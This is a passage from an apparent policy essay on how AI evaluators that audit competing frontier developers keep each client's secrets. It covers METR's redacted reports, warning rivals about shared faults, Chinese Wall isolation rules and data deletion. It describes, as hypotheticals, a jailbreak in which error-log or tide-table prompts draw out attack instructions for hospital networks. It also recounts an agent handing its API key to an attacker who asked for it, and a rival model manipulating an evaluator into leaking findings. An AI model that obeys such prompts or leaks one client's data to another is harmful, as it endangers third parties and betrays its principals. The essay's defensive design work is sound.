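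Most of these precautions make developers harder to compare. Buck, who works at Redwood Research, sees a tradeoff, because easy comparisons put pressure on companies to behave better but also give them more reason to withhold private information from an evaluator. An evaluator that mainly wants to inform people about the overall level of risk may therefore do better to avoid such comparisons.

### METR's report on four competing developers

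METR largely made that choice in its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. METR asked whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that in February and March the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them highly robust.

After METR wrote its private reports, each company approved what could become public and could have details about itself redacted or made anonymous. METR sent all four companies a draft of the public report a week before publication. It made small changes in response to their comments, but the companies had no right to approve the report as a whole.

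Any company could also leave silently before approving the use of its information. This protected companies that were nervous about joining, since nobody can tell whether a developer missing from the report withdrew, declined or was never invited. But readers also can't tell whether a company left because its private report was bad. If companies with worse results were more likely to leave, the published picture would be too favourable, and readers couldn't correct for it.

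METR acknowledged that the companies also removed a number of interesting details that supported its main claims. It mentioned a redaction only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. In some cases it left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies, and Buck classifies the report as "very hard (deliberately)" to compare across developers. The report would give little help to a customer or regulator who wanted to know which of the four had the weakest safeguards.

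Leaving out names protects a company less well from the other participants than from the public. Suppose an evaluator reported, without naming the company, that one of the four kept poor records of its internal AI use. An outsider would have four candidates. A participant that knew its own records were excellent would have three, and might rule out another based on what it had heard from former employees. An AI evaluator that published findings without names would need to check them against what each client already knows, because a finding that is anonymous to the public may identify one client to another.

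### What Anthropic removed from METR's November assessment

METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research covered only one developer, so leaving out the name could not protect anything. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR had access from 12 August to 29 October, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what it received: measurements from each stage of training, the computing power used in each area, benchmark scores for internal models, forecasts for a future model and interviews with staff. A competitor could use this kind of material to plan its own research.

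Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or three times as fast would not have surprised them. METR could publish this conclusion and disclose how heavily Anthropic had redacted the evidence. It included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked METR to remove.

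Readers therefore got the result but only part of the reasoning. One published piece of evidence was a composite of benchmark scores that had risen at about 1.9 times its earlier rate. The figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about task difficulty, and METR said most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well. METR's confidence in a doubling also came from evidence that readers couldn't see. Brinsa reports that METR said this left readers relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

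Mowshowitz notes that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. That may have been the biggest loss, because without the analysis an outside scientist can't judge whether METR looked in the right places.

Competitors could still learn quite a lot from the public version. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, and attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to AI by October 2026, with substantial uncertainty. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and that with AI assistance they now tried far more ideas. A rival could respond by spending more on AI research assistants. None of this counts as cross-engagement leakage, because Anthropic had the chance to remove it, but it shows that competitors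 can learn something even from a heavily redacted version.

The arrangement also exposed what Anthropic's own publication had obscured about how much AI had sped up its research. In August, Anthropic told the public that the research was significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. In the private version, which METR could read, Anthropic put its central estimate just below twice as fast and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

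Another METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), had appeared two weeks earlier and relied only on Anthropic's internal risk report. The table compares the three arrangements.

| | Four developers (May) | Misalignment review (October) | Acceleration assessment (November) |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's material | Internal models and non-public information from each company | One internal report | Internal data and staff interviews |
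| The company's powers | Approve, redact or anonymise its own information, or leave silently | Veto or redact the review | Redact any non-public information |
| What readers know about redactions | Only those METR thought highly relevant | There were none | They cover most of the most informative evidence |

Anthropic removed nothing in October, even though it had the most power then and could have stopped publication. It removed the most in November, when METR had seen the most. Deep access probably makes heavy redaction more likely, because the evaluator's reasoning then depends on secrets that a lighter review would not have involved.

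The dispute over the November redactions reached the UK parliament when a House of Commons committee asked Anthropic for the full report. The company's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), refused on 4 December, but accepted that this made METR's work hard to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that commercial sensitivity was a reason not to publish the material, but didn't prevent the company from showing it to the committee in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

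In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at the evaluator METR but was giving a personal opinion, argues that companies should publish much more so that outsiders can read the evidence and form their own view of the risk. Publication would also let scientists judge how good the evaluators are, and it would help competitors learn from one another about safety, because sharing details privately is socially and legally difficult. It also helps an evaluator with rival clients, because anything it publishes with A's agreement reaches every competitor at the same time, so B gains nothing from having hired the same evaluator.

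Cotra accepts that companies will need some redactions to protect intellectual property, but deciding what they may redact is harder. SecureBio lets developers identify confidential business information in its reports but does not let them remove unfavourable results. This rule works well for safety failures, which a developer could otherwise conceal by claiming commercial secrecy. It would not have settled the argument in November, because Anthropic's stated worry was that the evidence would help its competitors move faster.

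### A fault that B probably shares

An evaluator's duties conflict most sharply over a dangerous weakness. Suppose it finds that error-log prompts get developer A's model to give working instructions for attacks on hospital networks. Developer B's model has similar safeguards and probably the same weakness. A is still working on a fix, and B doesn't know about the problem.

The first argument for silence is that A gave the evaluator access to its unreleased model on the understanding that only A would receive the findings, and nobody else had a right to them. If A discovers that the evaluator warned B, it may also restrict access next time, as may every other developer that hears about it. The evaluator would then find fewer faults in all their models, which could lead to more deaths in the long run than one timely warning would prevent. METR has acknowledged that its work depends on strong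 relationships with companies and that this affected its judgement calls.

Fair competition also matters, because A spent money and staff time on the audit and B would get its most useful result for free. B could also try the attack on A's public products or pass the finding to a journalist. Each additional person who knows about an unrepaired fault slightly increases the chance that an attacker learns of it.

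A can promise the evaluator access in return for silence, but the hospitals never agreed to that bargain, and the people at risk from B's model get nothing from it. Repairing only A's model may hardly help them, because an attacker who can no longer exploit A's model can try B's. A also has a much weaker claim to secrecy here than over a training method. It has a legitimate interest in keeping its own weakness quiet until it is repaired, but no legitimate interest in B's model remaining dangerous.

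The risk of losing future access is the strongest reason for silence, but it is a better argument for predictable disclosure rules than for never warning anyone. A surprise disclosure would damage trust much more than one made under terms A had accepted beforehand. A might even welcome such terms, since the next warning could be about a fault in its own model. The case for a warning seems stronger when the fault is serious and B probably has it, as long as the warning reveals no more about A than it has to. A minor fault, or one that depends on something peculiar to A's system, wouldn't justify breaching A's confidentiality.

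### Ways to warn B

The evaluator should normally start by asking A to consent to the warning. A has good reasons to agree, particularly once it has repaired its own model, and a warning given with A's consent breaches nobody's confidence.

Even asking A for permission to tell B can leak information, because A learns that B is a client and may guess that B's model has the fault. It would be better for the evaluator to ask, after every serious finding, whether it may tell "other developers", so that A learns nothing about any one competitor from the question. If A says no, the evaluator must still decide whether to warn B, and a warning would now go against an explicit refusal.

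A delayed warning without attribution gives A time to fix the fault. The evaluator tells B that "a model from another developer" failed in this way, and leaves out the date, the system and the exact wording of the prompts. B still learns that some competitor had the fault, and in a field this small it can often guess which. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 12 model evaluations that METR carried out in partnership with developers, all of them on models from OpenAI or Anthropic. (Google and Meta also took part in the May report.) If METR sent either company an unattributed warning a month after evaluating the other's model, the other company would be the obvious guess. Such a guess would harm A less after the fault was fixed, though it might still embarrass A.

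Meanwhile, B's users remain exposed. If we assume that outsiders have a 1% chance each day of discovering the fault in B's model, they have a 26% chance of finding it before the warning arrives if it is delayed by 30 days, and a 60% chance if it is delayed by 90. A fixed deadline therefore makes more sense than waiting for A to finish its repair, because the repair might be difficult or A might have little reason to hurry.

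An intermediary could make it harder to guess whose model prompted a warning. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada says evaluators could securely pass jailbreak methods (ways of getting past a model's safeguards) to the developer of the tested model or to government institutes with an established role in AI safety. The guidance doesn't mention the developer's competitors. But an institute that receives reports from many evaluators, and also runs its own tests, could warn every developer without revealing whose model failed first. B would learn of the fault, but the warning could have come from many sources.

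The institute might still learn that A was the source, which could worry A if the same government regulates it. The evaluator could withhold A's name, but then the institute would have trouble checking the finding. Anthropic's refusal to give its unredacted report to a parliamentary committee suggests that developers won't automatically trust public bodies, though that material was much more valuable to rivals than one jailbreak. In the same letter, White praised Anthropic's work with the UK's AI Security Institute on the safety and security of its models. A technical institute that already tests a company's models is probably a better channel than a committee of politicians.

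Industry bodies are closer to the people who would fix the problem. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are AI developers, describes how they use outside assessors and warns that detailed information about safeguards could help someone bypass those safeguards. A warning through such a body could reach all its members at once, but they are A's competitors, and companies outside the body might hear nothing. If A were the only member that didn't ask for more details, the others could guess why. Cotra says people have tried sharing evidence privately between labs and found it very difficult.

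The remaining option is to settle the terms before the audit begins. In September 2026, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want narrower non-disclosure agreements, protection against retaliation, and a time limit on redactions. Under their proposal, companies could redact only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, individual privacy, security and public safety. The letter covers publication, not private warnings to a competitor, but an audit contract could handle warnings similarly.

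Such a clause might give A 30 days to repair any fault the evaluator finds that could cause serious harm and probably exists in other developers' systems. The evaluator would then send the other developers a description of the attack and a test for it, without A's name or transcripts. The clause would shorten the deadline if somebody was already exploiting the fault, and it would name who decides whether a finding qualifies. Every client would sign the same clause.

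B would still learn that a competitor had the fault, and could count back 30 days to estimate when the evaluator found it. The evaluator could blur the date by sending warnings only on the first of the month. Despite the leak, this seems the best of the four options, because A knows the risk before it grants access and gets the same protection in return. But the evaluator needs enough bargaining power to insist on the clause, and a developer with several evaluators to choose from might prefer one that doesn't warn competitors.

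### When no terms exist

If an AI evaluator finds such a fault under a contract that says nothing about warnings, it should report the fault to A straight away and explain why other developers may have it. It should let a responsible person at the organisation that runs the evaluator decide whether to warn B, rather than contact B on its own judgement. It can draft the minimal warning in the meantime, so that it is ready if that person decides to send it.

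One reason for this restraint is that models are still unreliable at deciding who may receive which details, as the experiments with office assistants showed. Another is that B's model could exploit the evaluator's willingness to warn. The evaluator reads everything B's model writes, and the model might claim that lives depend on knowing what happened at other developers. A human consultant could also be fooled by this, but many copies of an AI evaluator may be working at once, and an argument that persuades one will probably persuade the others.

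The evaluator also shouldn't add error-log prompts to B's audit without telling anyone. That might protect B's users, but it would hide the decision from A and from the people who are supposed to make it. If the evaluator has to leave those prompts out, though, it can't honestly tell B, without qualification, that B's safeguards are sound. The operator could therefore state in every report, in the same words, that the evaluator may hold confidential information it was not free to use. Because the statement would appear whether or not there was a secret, B could infer nothing from it.

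Restraint is risky because the people who run the evaluator may also prefer silence, since they want A's business or its continued cooperation. A isn't neutral either, B can't take part in the decision without learning the secret, and the company that supplies the underlying model may compete with both. The decision should therefore go to a senior person at the evaluation organisation who works on neither client's audit, with a short deadline and a duty to record the reasons. If A refuses consent and the danger is severe, that person should be able to go to a government institute, which has much less commercial interest in the outcome.

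It is harder to say what an AI evaluator should do if everyone it reports to ignores a serious and immediate danger. A rule against acting alone would then protect the wrong people. But if the evaluator sometimes broke confidence on its own judgement, every developer would have a reason to withhold the evidence that reveals such dangers, and the evaluator's operator could not easily tell a justified warning from a mistaken or manipulated one. For now, it is safer to give the evaluator a second person to report to, outside the organisation that runs it, and to tell every client about this person beforehand.

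## Keeping instances, records and teams separate

An evaluation organisation that works for both developer A and developer B can prevent many of these leaks by keeping the two engagements apart. Instance isolation means running each engagement on a separate copy of the AI evaluator, with its own memory, storage, credentials and logs. Financial firms that advise competing companies have long separated their analysts for the same reason. An evaluation organisation can go further, because it can start B's engagement with a copy of the same evaluator that has never had access to A's data.

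### Seven layers

Each row of the table assumes that the organisation has separated every layer except the one named there.

| Layer | How to separate it | What crosses if A and B share it |
|---|---|---|
| Model session | Start a new session with an empty context | A's documents, prompts and results, word for word |
| Memory store | Give each client its own store | Notes on what worked against A's model |
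| Files and code | Give each engagement its own folders and its own copy of the test code | Leftover transcripts, revealing file names, test scripts in the order that suited A |
| Credentials | Issue keys that open one client's systems and then expire | Nothing at first, but B's copy can fetch A's records |
| Caches | Keep a separate cache for each engagement | Timing hints that somebody recently sent a certain prompt |
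| Logs | Store them apart and limit who can search them | Almost everything, to any person or program that reads them |
| People | Assign different supervisors to A and B | Whatever the supervisors remember |

Credentials deserve the most attention, because a shared key can defeat the other layers of separation. If the evaluator copy working for developer B holds a key that also opens developer A's memory store, it can read A's data even though the two stores are separate.

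Logs are easy to forget because the people who read them are often engineers with no part in either audit. An engineer fixing a crash in April might search every log for an error message and come across A's transcripts. Keeping logs together also helps with security. METR sends the logs from most of its platforms to one central system, which checks them for signs of a break-in. An operator can do this without mixing clients' secrets by centrally recording only who opened which file and when, and keeping the transcripts in separate stores.

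### METR's barriers and two near-misses

METR, whose evaluators are people, sorts its information into six confidentiality levels, from public information to information restricted to a small group inside the organisation. Chat channels and documents have the level as a prefix, so staff don't have to remember how secret something is. Only the researchers evaluating a nonpublic model can generate or see its outputs, and the evaluation platform hides the transcripts from everyone else. METR also makes a private copy of its agents and analysis code for each evaluation. Staff refer to models by their animal codenames even when both people in a conversation know which model they mean, and they say "playful-panda lab" instead of the developer's name. When someone makes a mistake, METR logs it and reviews what went wrong.

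The private code copies are a good precaution that an AI evaluator's operator could easily adopt. They prevent a test script adapted for A from ending up unnoticed in B's audit. But METR shares its own methods, tasks and infrastructure more widely among its staff, so a lesson from A's evaluation could still affect B's through an improvement to the general method. METR's published description also includes no rule barring researchers who have evaluated one developer's model from evaluating a rival's.

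METR's two security incidents in 2026 tested such barriers. In March, an attacker stole an API key belonging to an account for public models. A researcher had put the key on a personal cloud server, where agents ran behind a login page. According to METR, the app was "vibe-coded" (written largely by AI), and a fault in it silently disabled the login. The attacker found the site and asked one of the agents for its key, which the agent provided.

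The theft continued for three weeks. METR was used to heavy usage and strange error messages from its own large evaluations, and it received no bill that might have alerted it because the model's developer had provided the credits for free. But neither the researcher nor the key had access to confidential models or data, so keeping credentials separate prevented the expensive theft from also causing a leak. An operator should also assume that an AI evaluator will hand over any key it holds if somebody asks in the right way, and should therefore never give B's copy a key to A's records.

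In May, METR failed to keep sensitive model data separate from non-sensitive data. Its public website for viewing transcripts exposed a tool for querying a database, and a bug in the tool made it possible to read unpublished results. The database was supposed to hold only data from non-sensitive models, but it also contained some sensitive model data by mistake. METR took the site down when it learned that attackers were targeting it, then restored it a few days later without noticing the bug. An independent security researcher eventually found the bug and reported it. The attackers had probed the same tool in passing, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the bug.

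Neither incident involved a rival developer, but the misfiled data is more worrying for an AI evaluator, because access rules don't help if A's transcripts are in the wrong store. An automated evaluator would file thousands of transcripts without human review. To catch misfiled ones, its operator could plant a different canary in each client's records and regularly search every other store for it. METR responded to the May incident by moving its public applications to an environment separate from its internal systems, so that a mistake in one could no longer expose the other.

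### The Chinese Wall rule

Brewer and Nash turned the financial firms' practice into an exact rule in *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (1989). Their example was an analyst who advises companies and must not use one client's inside information when advising its competitor. The UK Stock Exchange's requirements for information barriers then had the force of law, and a firm could defend itself against some criminal charges by showing that it had followed them.

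The rule groups all files about one company into a dataset, and the datasets of competing companies into a conflict class. Let y(o) be the company that a file o concerns and x(o) the conflict class of that company. An analyst may open o only if, for every file c that the analyst has ever opened,

x(c) ≠ x(o) or y(c) = y(o).

In words, each earlier file must concern either the same company or a company in a different conflict class.

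Suppose the evaluation organisation has three clients: AI developers A and B, and a hospital. A new analyst may start with any of them. Once she opens a file about one developer, the rule bars her from all files about the other, regardless of how secret each file is. She may still read everything about the first developer and the hospital.

The bar never expires, because it depends on what the analyst has read. Withdrawing her access to A's files in April doesn't make her eligible to work on B. Brewer and Nash give the example of a manager who needs a substitute for a sick colleague. A list of current permissions won't show whether the substitute has already read a competitor's files, so the organisation has to keep a history of who has opened which files.

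They also prove that a firm needs at least as many analysts as there are companies in its largest conflict class. The four developers in METR's May report would require four analysts, or 24 if each developer had a team of six, the size of METR's team at Anthropic and Apollo's at OpenAI. None of the 24 could ever move to another of the four developers. Few evaluation organisations have that many qualified people.

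#### Leaks through a third client

A rule limiting what each analyst may read does not prevent every leak, because information can pass through a shared client's file. Suppose one analyst works for A and the hospital, while another works for B and the hospital, as the rule allows. If the first analyst writes A's error-log weakness into the hospital's file, perhaps as background to a security recommendation, the second can read it there and use it at B.

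Brewer and Nash therefore add a rule that nobody may write to one company's file while able to read confidential information about another company. Disguised ("sanitised") information is exempt, and everyone may read it. They show that these two rules prevent confidential information from leaving its company's dataset.

Sandhu (1992), in *Lattice-Based Enforcement of Chinese Walls*, objected that the writing rule is too strict to use, because an analyst who had read files about both A and the hospital could no longer write anything into the system, even about the hospital. He thought it was a mistake to apply one rule to both people and programs. In his version, a person may learn about both A and the hospital, but each program she runs is confined to the information its session needs. When the analyst logs in to work on A, her software can read A's files and public material, and in the stricter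 variant can write only to A's files. To write about the hospital, she opens another session.

His labels have one position for each conflict class. A file about A is labelled (A, –), a file about the hospital is labelled (–, H), and a document that draws on both is labelled (A, H). A document that combined A and B would need two names in the same position, so it gets a special label that bars every person and program in the system from reading it. A coordinating agent's notes on both audits would get the same label.

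Sandhu also acknowledged that software cannot stop a dishonest consultant from telephoning a newspaper. It can realistically target Trojan horses, which are programs that secretly do something their users never intended. For an AI evaluator, the nearest equivalent is text from B's model that tricks the evaluator into looking up what it found at A. This fails if the copy of the evaluator working for B has no access to A's records.

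The conflict classes don't always match real competition. According to *Chinese Wall Security Policy Model*, Lin found a major flaw in Brewer and Nash's original proof in the year it appeared. Their model allows each company only one class. If A sells coding agents, C sells medical models and B sells both, then B competes with A and C, but A and C don't compete with each other. Putting all three in one class would needlessly keep A's analysts away from C. An evaluator could instead keep a list of competing pairs and let each client object to missing pairs.

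### What a clean copy leaves behind

A person who has audited developer A can't unlearn what she learned, even if she promises not to use it. An AI evaluator's operator can shut down the copy that audited A, then start developer B's audit from the same saved version that A's audit started from. If the new copy has no access to A's records, it has none of what the first copy learned. The operator can also replace a copy that fails in the middle of an audit, without the trouble of finding a substitute for a sick colleague.

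Brewer and Nash explicitly warned against treating each combination of person and program as a separate reader, which looks similar to treating each copy of an AI evaluator as one. An analyst could then read about A in one program and about B in another without technically breaking the rule. That would be cheating, because the analyst would remember both. Two copies of an AI evaluator don't share a memory in this way, so it is reasonable to apply the rule to each copy separately, although other things can connect them.

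If an evaluator is trained on developer A's audit log, its weights retain what it learned. Sandhu noted that someone who arrives with inside knowledge should begin with a label that reflects it. By the same logic, a model trained on A's log should carry A's label from the start, which would bar it from auditing A's competitor B. The operator could record which clients' data went into each version of the weights, and keep an older version, trained without a client's data, for auditing that client's competitors.

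The copies also share their instructions. Suppose an engineer reads A's results and adds "Begin with unusual text formats" to the evaluator's standing instructions. Every clean copy started afterwards will follow that instruction, including those that evaluate B. The instruction names no company, and the engineer may consider it ordinary maintenance. To prevent this, the operator can freeze the instructions and test library at the start of B's engagement and record the reason for every later change.

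Leaks through human supervisors are the hardest to prevent. A supervisor who approved A's report in March may look at B's first results in April and ask whether the evaluator has tried log formats, without remembering that the idea came from A's report. The Chinese Wall rule would require a different supervisor for each developer, but this is easier than separating whole teams of human evaluators. If one person can supervise an AI audit that would otherwise take six people, four developers need four supervisors instead of 24 staff.

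Supervisors could also stay out of the choice of tests until the evaluator has finished its first round. A supervisor who then suggests an attack would have to record the suggestion and its source. This would catch some absent-minded reuse of ideas from other engagements, though it wouldn't stop a dishonest person.

### Who may enter, and whom they may talk to

A client can set some of these barriers itself. Transluce staff need OpenAI's approval to take part in its pilot, and OpenAI may screen them for security, confidentiality or conflict-of-interest problems. Developer A could use the same power to refuse someone who had just finished an audit at B. But a company could also use it to keep out the assessors it finds most troublesome. Transluce has promised to publish which requests for further access OpenAI declined and how the refusals affected Transluce's conclusions. It would also be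 useful to publish how many staff OpenAI rejected and the general reason for each rejection.

The rules are harder to enforce once assessors work on site. Apollo Research describes its access at OpenAI as "scoped", but people who work inside a company for months will hear things that fall outside any scope. An employee may mention a release date over lunch or explain a training method to be helpful. A sensible contact rule would require the assessor to end a conversation as soon as an employee starts to share secrets without approval, and to tell both organisations. OpenAI has agreed that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so readers could learn whether such rules had prevented it from asking important questions.

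An AI evaluator would need an equivalent rule, since it reads whatever a client's staff type or upload. It could stop at an unexpected document, avoid summarising it, and ask a named person at the client whether the document belongs to the engagement. The operator can then discard the session and restart from a copy made before the document arrived, whereas a human assessor cannot forget an overheard release date.

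### Rivals as clients and as owners

Many evaluators now refer to a common standard, *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, which the AI Evaluator Forum published in December 2025. Transluce will use it to describe the conditions of its pilot. The Forum is a network of evaluators that Transluce founded and chairs, according to Transluce's *Governance* page, so Transluce will be reporting against a standard from its own network.

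AEF-1 addresses competitors, but Bak-Coleman finds the protection weak. He says the standard requires an evaluator to disclose that a competitor owns part of it, but doesn't expressly bar a competitor from controlling it. An ownership rule also doesn't cover an evaluator that works for one developer in March and a competing developer in April, because a client need not own any part of the evaluator.

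Bak-Coleman also argues that AEF-1's check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. In his invented example, a man leaves the AI company he co-founded, starts an evaluation organisation, and receives a lucrative offer from his old company while he is evaluating it. Bak-Coleman worries that the evaluator will go easy on the company. If the offer came from a competitor instead, the evaluator might take the company's secrets to his new job, and keeping files separate would not prevent that.

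These objections are his answer to people involved in the AI Evaluator Forum, who had responded to an earlier post of his by pointing him to AEF-1. The Forum's open letter of September 2026 is already stricter on ownership than the rule he criticises. It says that frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluators embedded in them, or have other significant business with them. The Forum also wants evaluators to disclose and mitigate conflicts of interest.

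Yet the letter may make overlapping clients more common, because it asks every frontier AI company to embed several evaluation organisations and few exist. The AI Evaluator Forum also wants companies to let evaluators share how their conclusions differ. This is a useful check on the findings within one company, but if the same evaluators also work for competitors, someone might mention in any of these discussions what they saw elsewhere. A standard could deal with this by requiring evaluators to tell each client how many competitors they serve, how they separate the work, and which layers remain shared. The competitors' names would often have to stay secret.

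### RUSI's map of access and risks

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, published the most detailed public framework for securing evaluators' access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) draws on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts. Google, one of the developers that evaluators test, supported the project.

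The framework pairs types of access, such as querying a model, reading its weights or seeing its training data, with risks such as model theft and accidental exposure, and rates each pair as low, medium or high. It rates permission to change a model's weights as the most dangerous type of access, because an attacker could remove safety features or insert a hidden weakness. Hurel and colleagues describe the ratings as indicative and open to reclassification.

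It then lists controls for each risk. The table gives those that would do most to keep A's information away from B.

| Risk | Technical controls | Procedures | Contract terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction of a model's capabilities from inside knowledge | Access limited to the agreed task | Approval by need to know, review of query patterns | Limits on competing use of intellectual property |
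| Accidental exposure | Secure environments, tools against data loss | Security training, a plan for unexpected discoveries | Duty to report incidents |
| Stolen credentials | Hardware keys, minimal permissions | Monitoring for unusual activity | Security assessment before access begins |
| Access that outlasts the engagement | Credentials that expire automatically | Checklists for ending access | Fixed end dates, a search for dormant accounts |

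These are sound precautions, but none of the framework's risk categories covers an evaluator carrying one developer's information to another. Competitors appear only as possible attackers. This omission affects the ratings. The framework gives evaluation results, along with ordinary querying, the lowest overall risk of any type of access, although Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that results reveal known vulnerabilities and rate their accidental exposure as a high risk. If developer B obtained a list of developer A's unfixed weaknesses, that could be among the worst outcomes of the engagement for A.

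The framework also makes the developer responsible for every technical control. That works for A's own systems, where A can issue a key and cancel it. But A can't separate memory stores inside the evaluation organisation, and usually can't see whether they are separate. That organisation has to build the barriers, and A would need an outside inspection or a test with canaries to check them. Hardware-enforced isolation could give A stronger evidence for part of the system.

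### What separation costs

Isolation makes the evaluator repeat work. If B's model also has the error-log weakness, a copy with information about A's would test for it immediately, while a clean copy has to find it again. Suppose the clean copy uses error-log prompts in 5% of its attempts and they succeed 60% of the time. Each attempt then has a 3% chance of finding the weakness, so the copy needs about 33 attempts on average and has a 95% chance of finding it within 100. This adds little time for an AI system that can make hundreds of attempts in an afternoon.

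A clean copy is less likely to find a weakness that only a rare trick exposes. If the weakness appears only when the request looks like a tide table, and a clean copy would think of that once in 10,000 attempts, it has about a 3% chance of finding the weakness in a 300-attempt audit. B's users would lose real protection. An unusual trick is also the easiest to trace back to A, so isolation reduces protection most for weaknesses that are most clearly A's secret and least for those that many developers share.

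Memory can also improve an AI system's work in less dramatic ways, as the experiments with assistants showed, and a clean copy loses that benefit. It may repeat a mistake that a supervisor already corrected in an earlier copy's work at A. Some of what the earlier copy learned has nothing to do with A, such as how to recover when a test environment crashes, but strict isolation discards that too.

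Separation also makes it harder to compare results across clients. Two separate human teams may disagree about what counts as a serious fault, and neither can read the other's evidence to find out why. AI evaluators are easier to keep consistent, because the operator can use the same version of the judge model and the same grading instructions for both clients, and can check that the copies score alike by having each grade a fixed set of invented transcripts. But no copy has access to both clients' evidence, so connections between them still go unnoticed. The operator can recover some of the lost value by allowing a few general lessons to pass between engagements.

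### Passing reviewed lessons across the barrier

Brewer and Nash allowed for this with a store of sanitised information that every analyst may read. They assumed that sanitising is possible and did not discuss how to do it, but noted that it needs enough data to stop readers from working out where the information came from. An evaluator with three clients may not have enough data to prevent this.

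The writing rule bars anyone who has read A's confidential files from writing to the sanitised store. The reviewer has to read those files and write to the store, so the reviewer must be exempt from the rule, like the trusted "downgrader" in Rushby's model. The whole barrier then depends on how well the reviewer works.

The process could run as follows.

1. When A's audit ends, A's copy proposes lessons on a short form, which has room for the type of attack and the type of system but not for A's text, dates or exact success rates.
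2. A reviewer rejects any lesson that describes an unfixed fault, unless A consents to its release. The reviewer also considers how many clients it could have come from.
3. The reviewer rewrites the remaining lessons in more general terms and adds them to the test library at the next scheduled update.
4. Every later engagement uses the same library, including A's next audit.

In the tide-table case, the reviewer might reduce the finding to "try requests written as specialised tables". Suppose B's copy then spends a tenth of its attempts on such tables, and one in fifty of those is a tide table. Its chance of finding the fault in 300 attempts rises from about 2% to 30%. That is much lower than if it knew the trick, but B learns far less about A. A reviewer who wrote "tables and calendars, including tide tables" would reveal the trick.

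A good reviewer is hard to find. Developer A knows best which details would identify it and should be able to object, but it has little reason to approve anything that helps its competitor B. A member of the evaluation organisation's staff would understand the lessons better than an outsider, but would see every client's findings, and so should take no part in any audit and have no contact with clients' technical staff. The organisation also profits from a richer library, so its own reviewer might approve too much.

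An outside body could avoid that conflict and collect lessons from several evaluators, which would make each lesson harder to trace. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body for accreditation and funding, which could plausibly also review lessons. But such a body would hold every developer's secrets, so it should receive only the short forms.

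An AI reviewer could start afresh for each form and forget it afterwards, which no human reviewer can do. But models are still too unreliable at subtle confidentiality decisions to make the final decision. They could help with a simpler check, in which a separate model receives the rewritten lesson and public information about the clients, then guesses which client the lesson came from. With four clients, the model should be right about a quarter of the time if the lesson doesn't reveal its source. If it does clearly better over many lessons, the rewritten lessons are too specific.

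The best arrangement is probably to give A a right to object, have a person outside both audits decide, and use the guessing test to check that person's work. Rejected forms should go back into A's records, so that the operator erases them with everything else from the engagement.

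## Deletion and no-training guarantees

The operator must know where all the information from developer A's engagement is stored before it can erase it. By the end of the March audit, the finding about error-log prompts may be stored in eight places, some of them on other companies' computers. Suppose A's contract has an ordinary deletion clause that requires the evaluation organisation to return or destroy A's confidential information within 30 days of the final report.

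### Every copy of one finding

| Copy | What deleting it involves | Does the clause reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts and A's documents | Deleting the files, including downloads, crash reports and leftovers in test folders | Yes |
| Memory notes | Deleting A's notes and any later note that repeats their lessons | A's notes, but probably not the later ones |
| Summaries and drafts | Finding documents that discuss several clients and cutting A's part | Partly |
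| Search index | Removing the vectors and rebuilding the index | Easily overlooked |
| Backups | Waiting until they expire, or destroying the key that decrypts them | Contracts may exempt them |
| The model provider's logs | Waiting for the provider to delete them | Only if the clause covers suppliers |
| Test library and standing instructions | Reviewing every change since March and undoing those that came from A | Probably not |
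| Trained weights | Withdrawing the model and every model built from it | Probably not |

People forget to clear the search index because nobody reads it. Deleting a note may leave behind its vector, the list of numbers that represents the note in the index, and some databases only hide a deleted vector until the next clean-up. Morris and colleagues showed in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023) that software can often reconstruct a short passage from its vector.

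Material that the evaluator derived from A's records is harder to trace than the records themselves. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which an agent repeatedly turned its experience into reusable skills, some of them harmful. Deleting the harmful skills recovered little of the lost performance. Deleting every later skill derived from them recovered more, but not all of it.

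The evaluator could also derive other items from A's error-log note, such as a general lesson, a line in the standing instructions and a reordered test script. If the software records each item's sources when creating it, the operator can trace everything derived from A's transcripts and delete it. Without such a record, someone has to guess which of the evaluator's methods came from A. Research on this is fairly thin. In a collection of 435 works on agents with persistent state, Ding and colleagues found more about accumulating and retrieving information than about discarding it.

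Restoring a backup can undo a deletion. If the operator erases client A's notes in April and restores a March backup after a crash in May, the notes come back. The operator should therefore keep a list of deletions and repeat them after every restore. It could also encrypt each client's records with a separate key from the start. Destroying A's key would then make every encrypted copy of A's records unreadable, including those in backups, but any lesson that someone had already copied into the shared test library would remain there.

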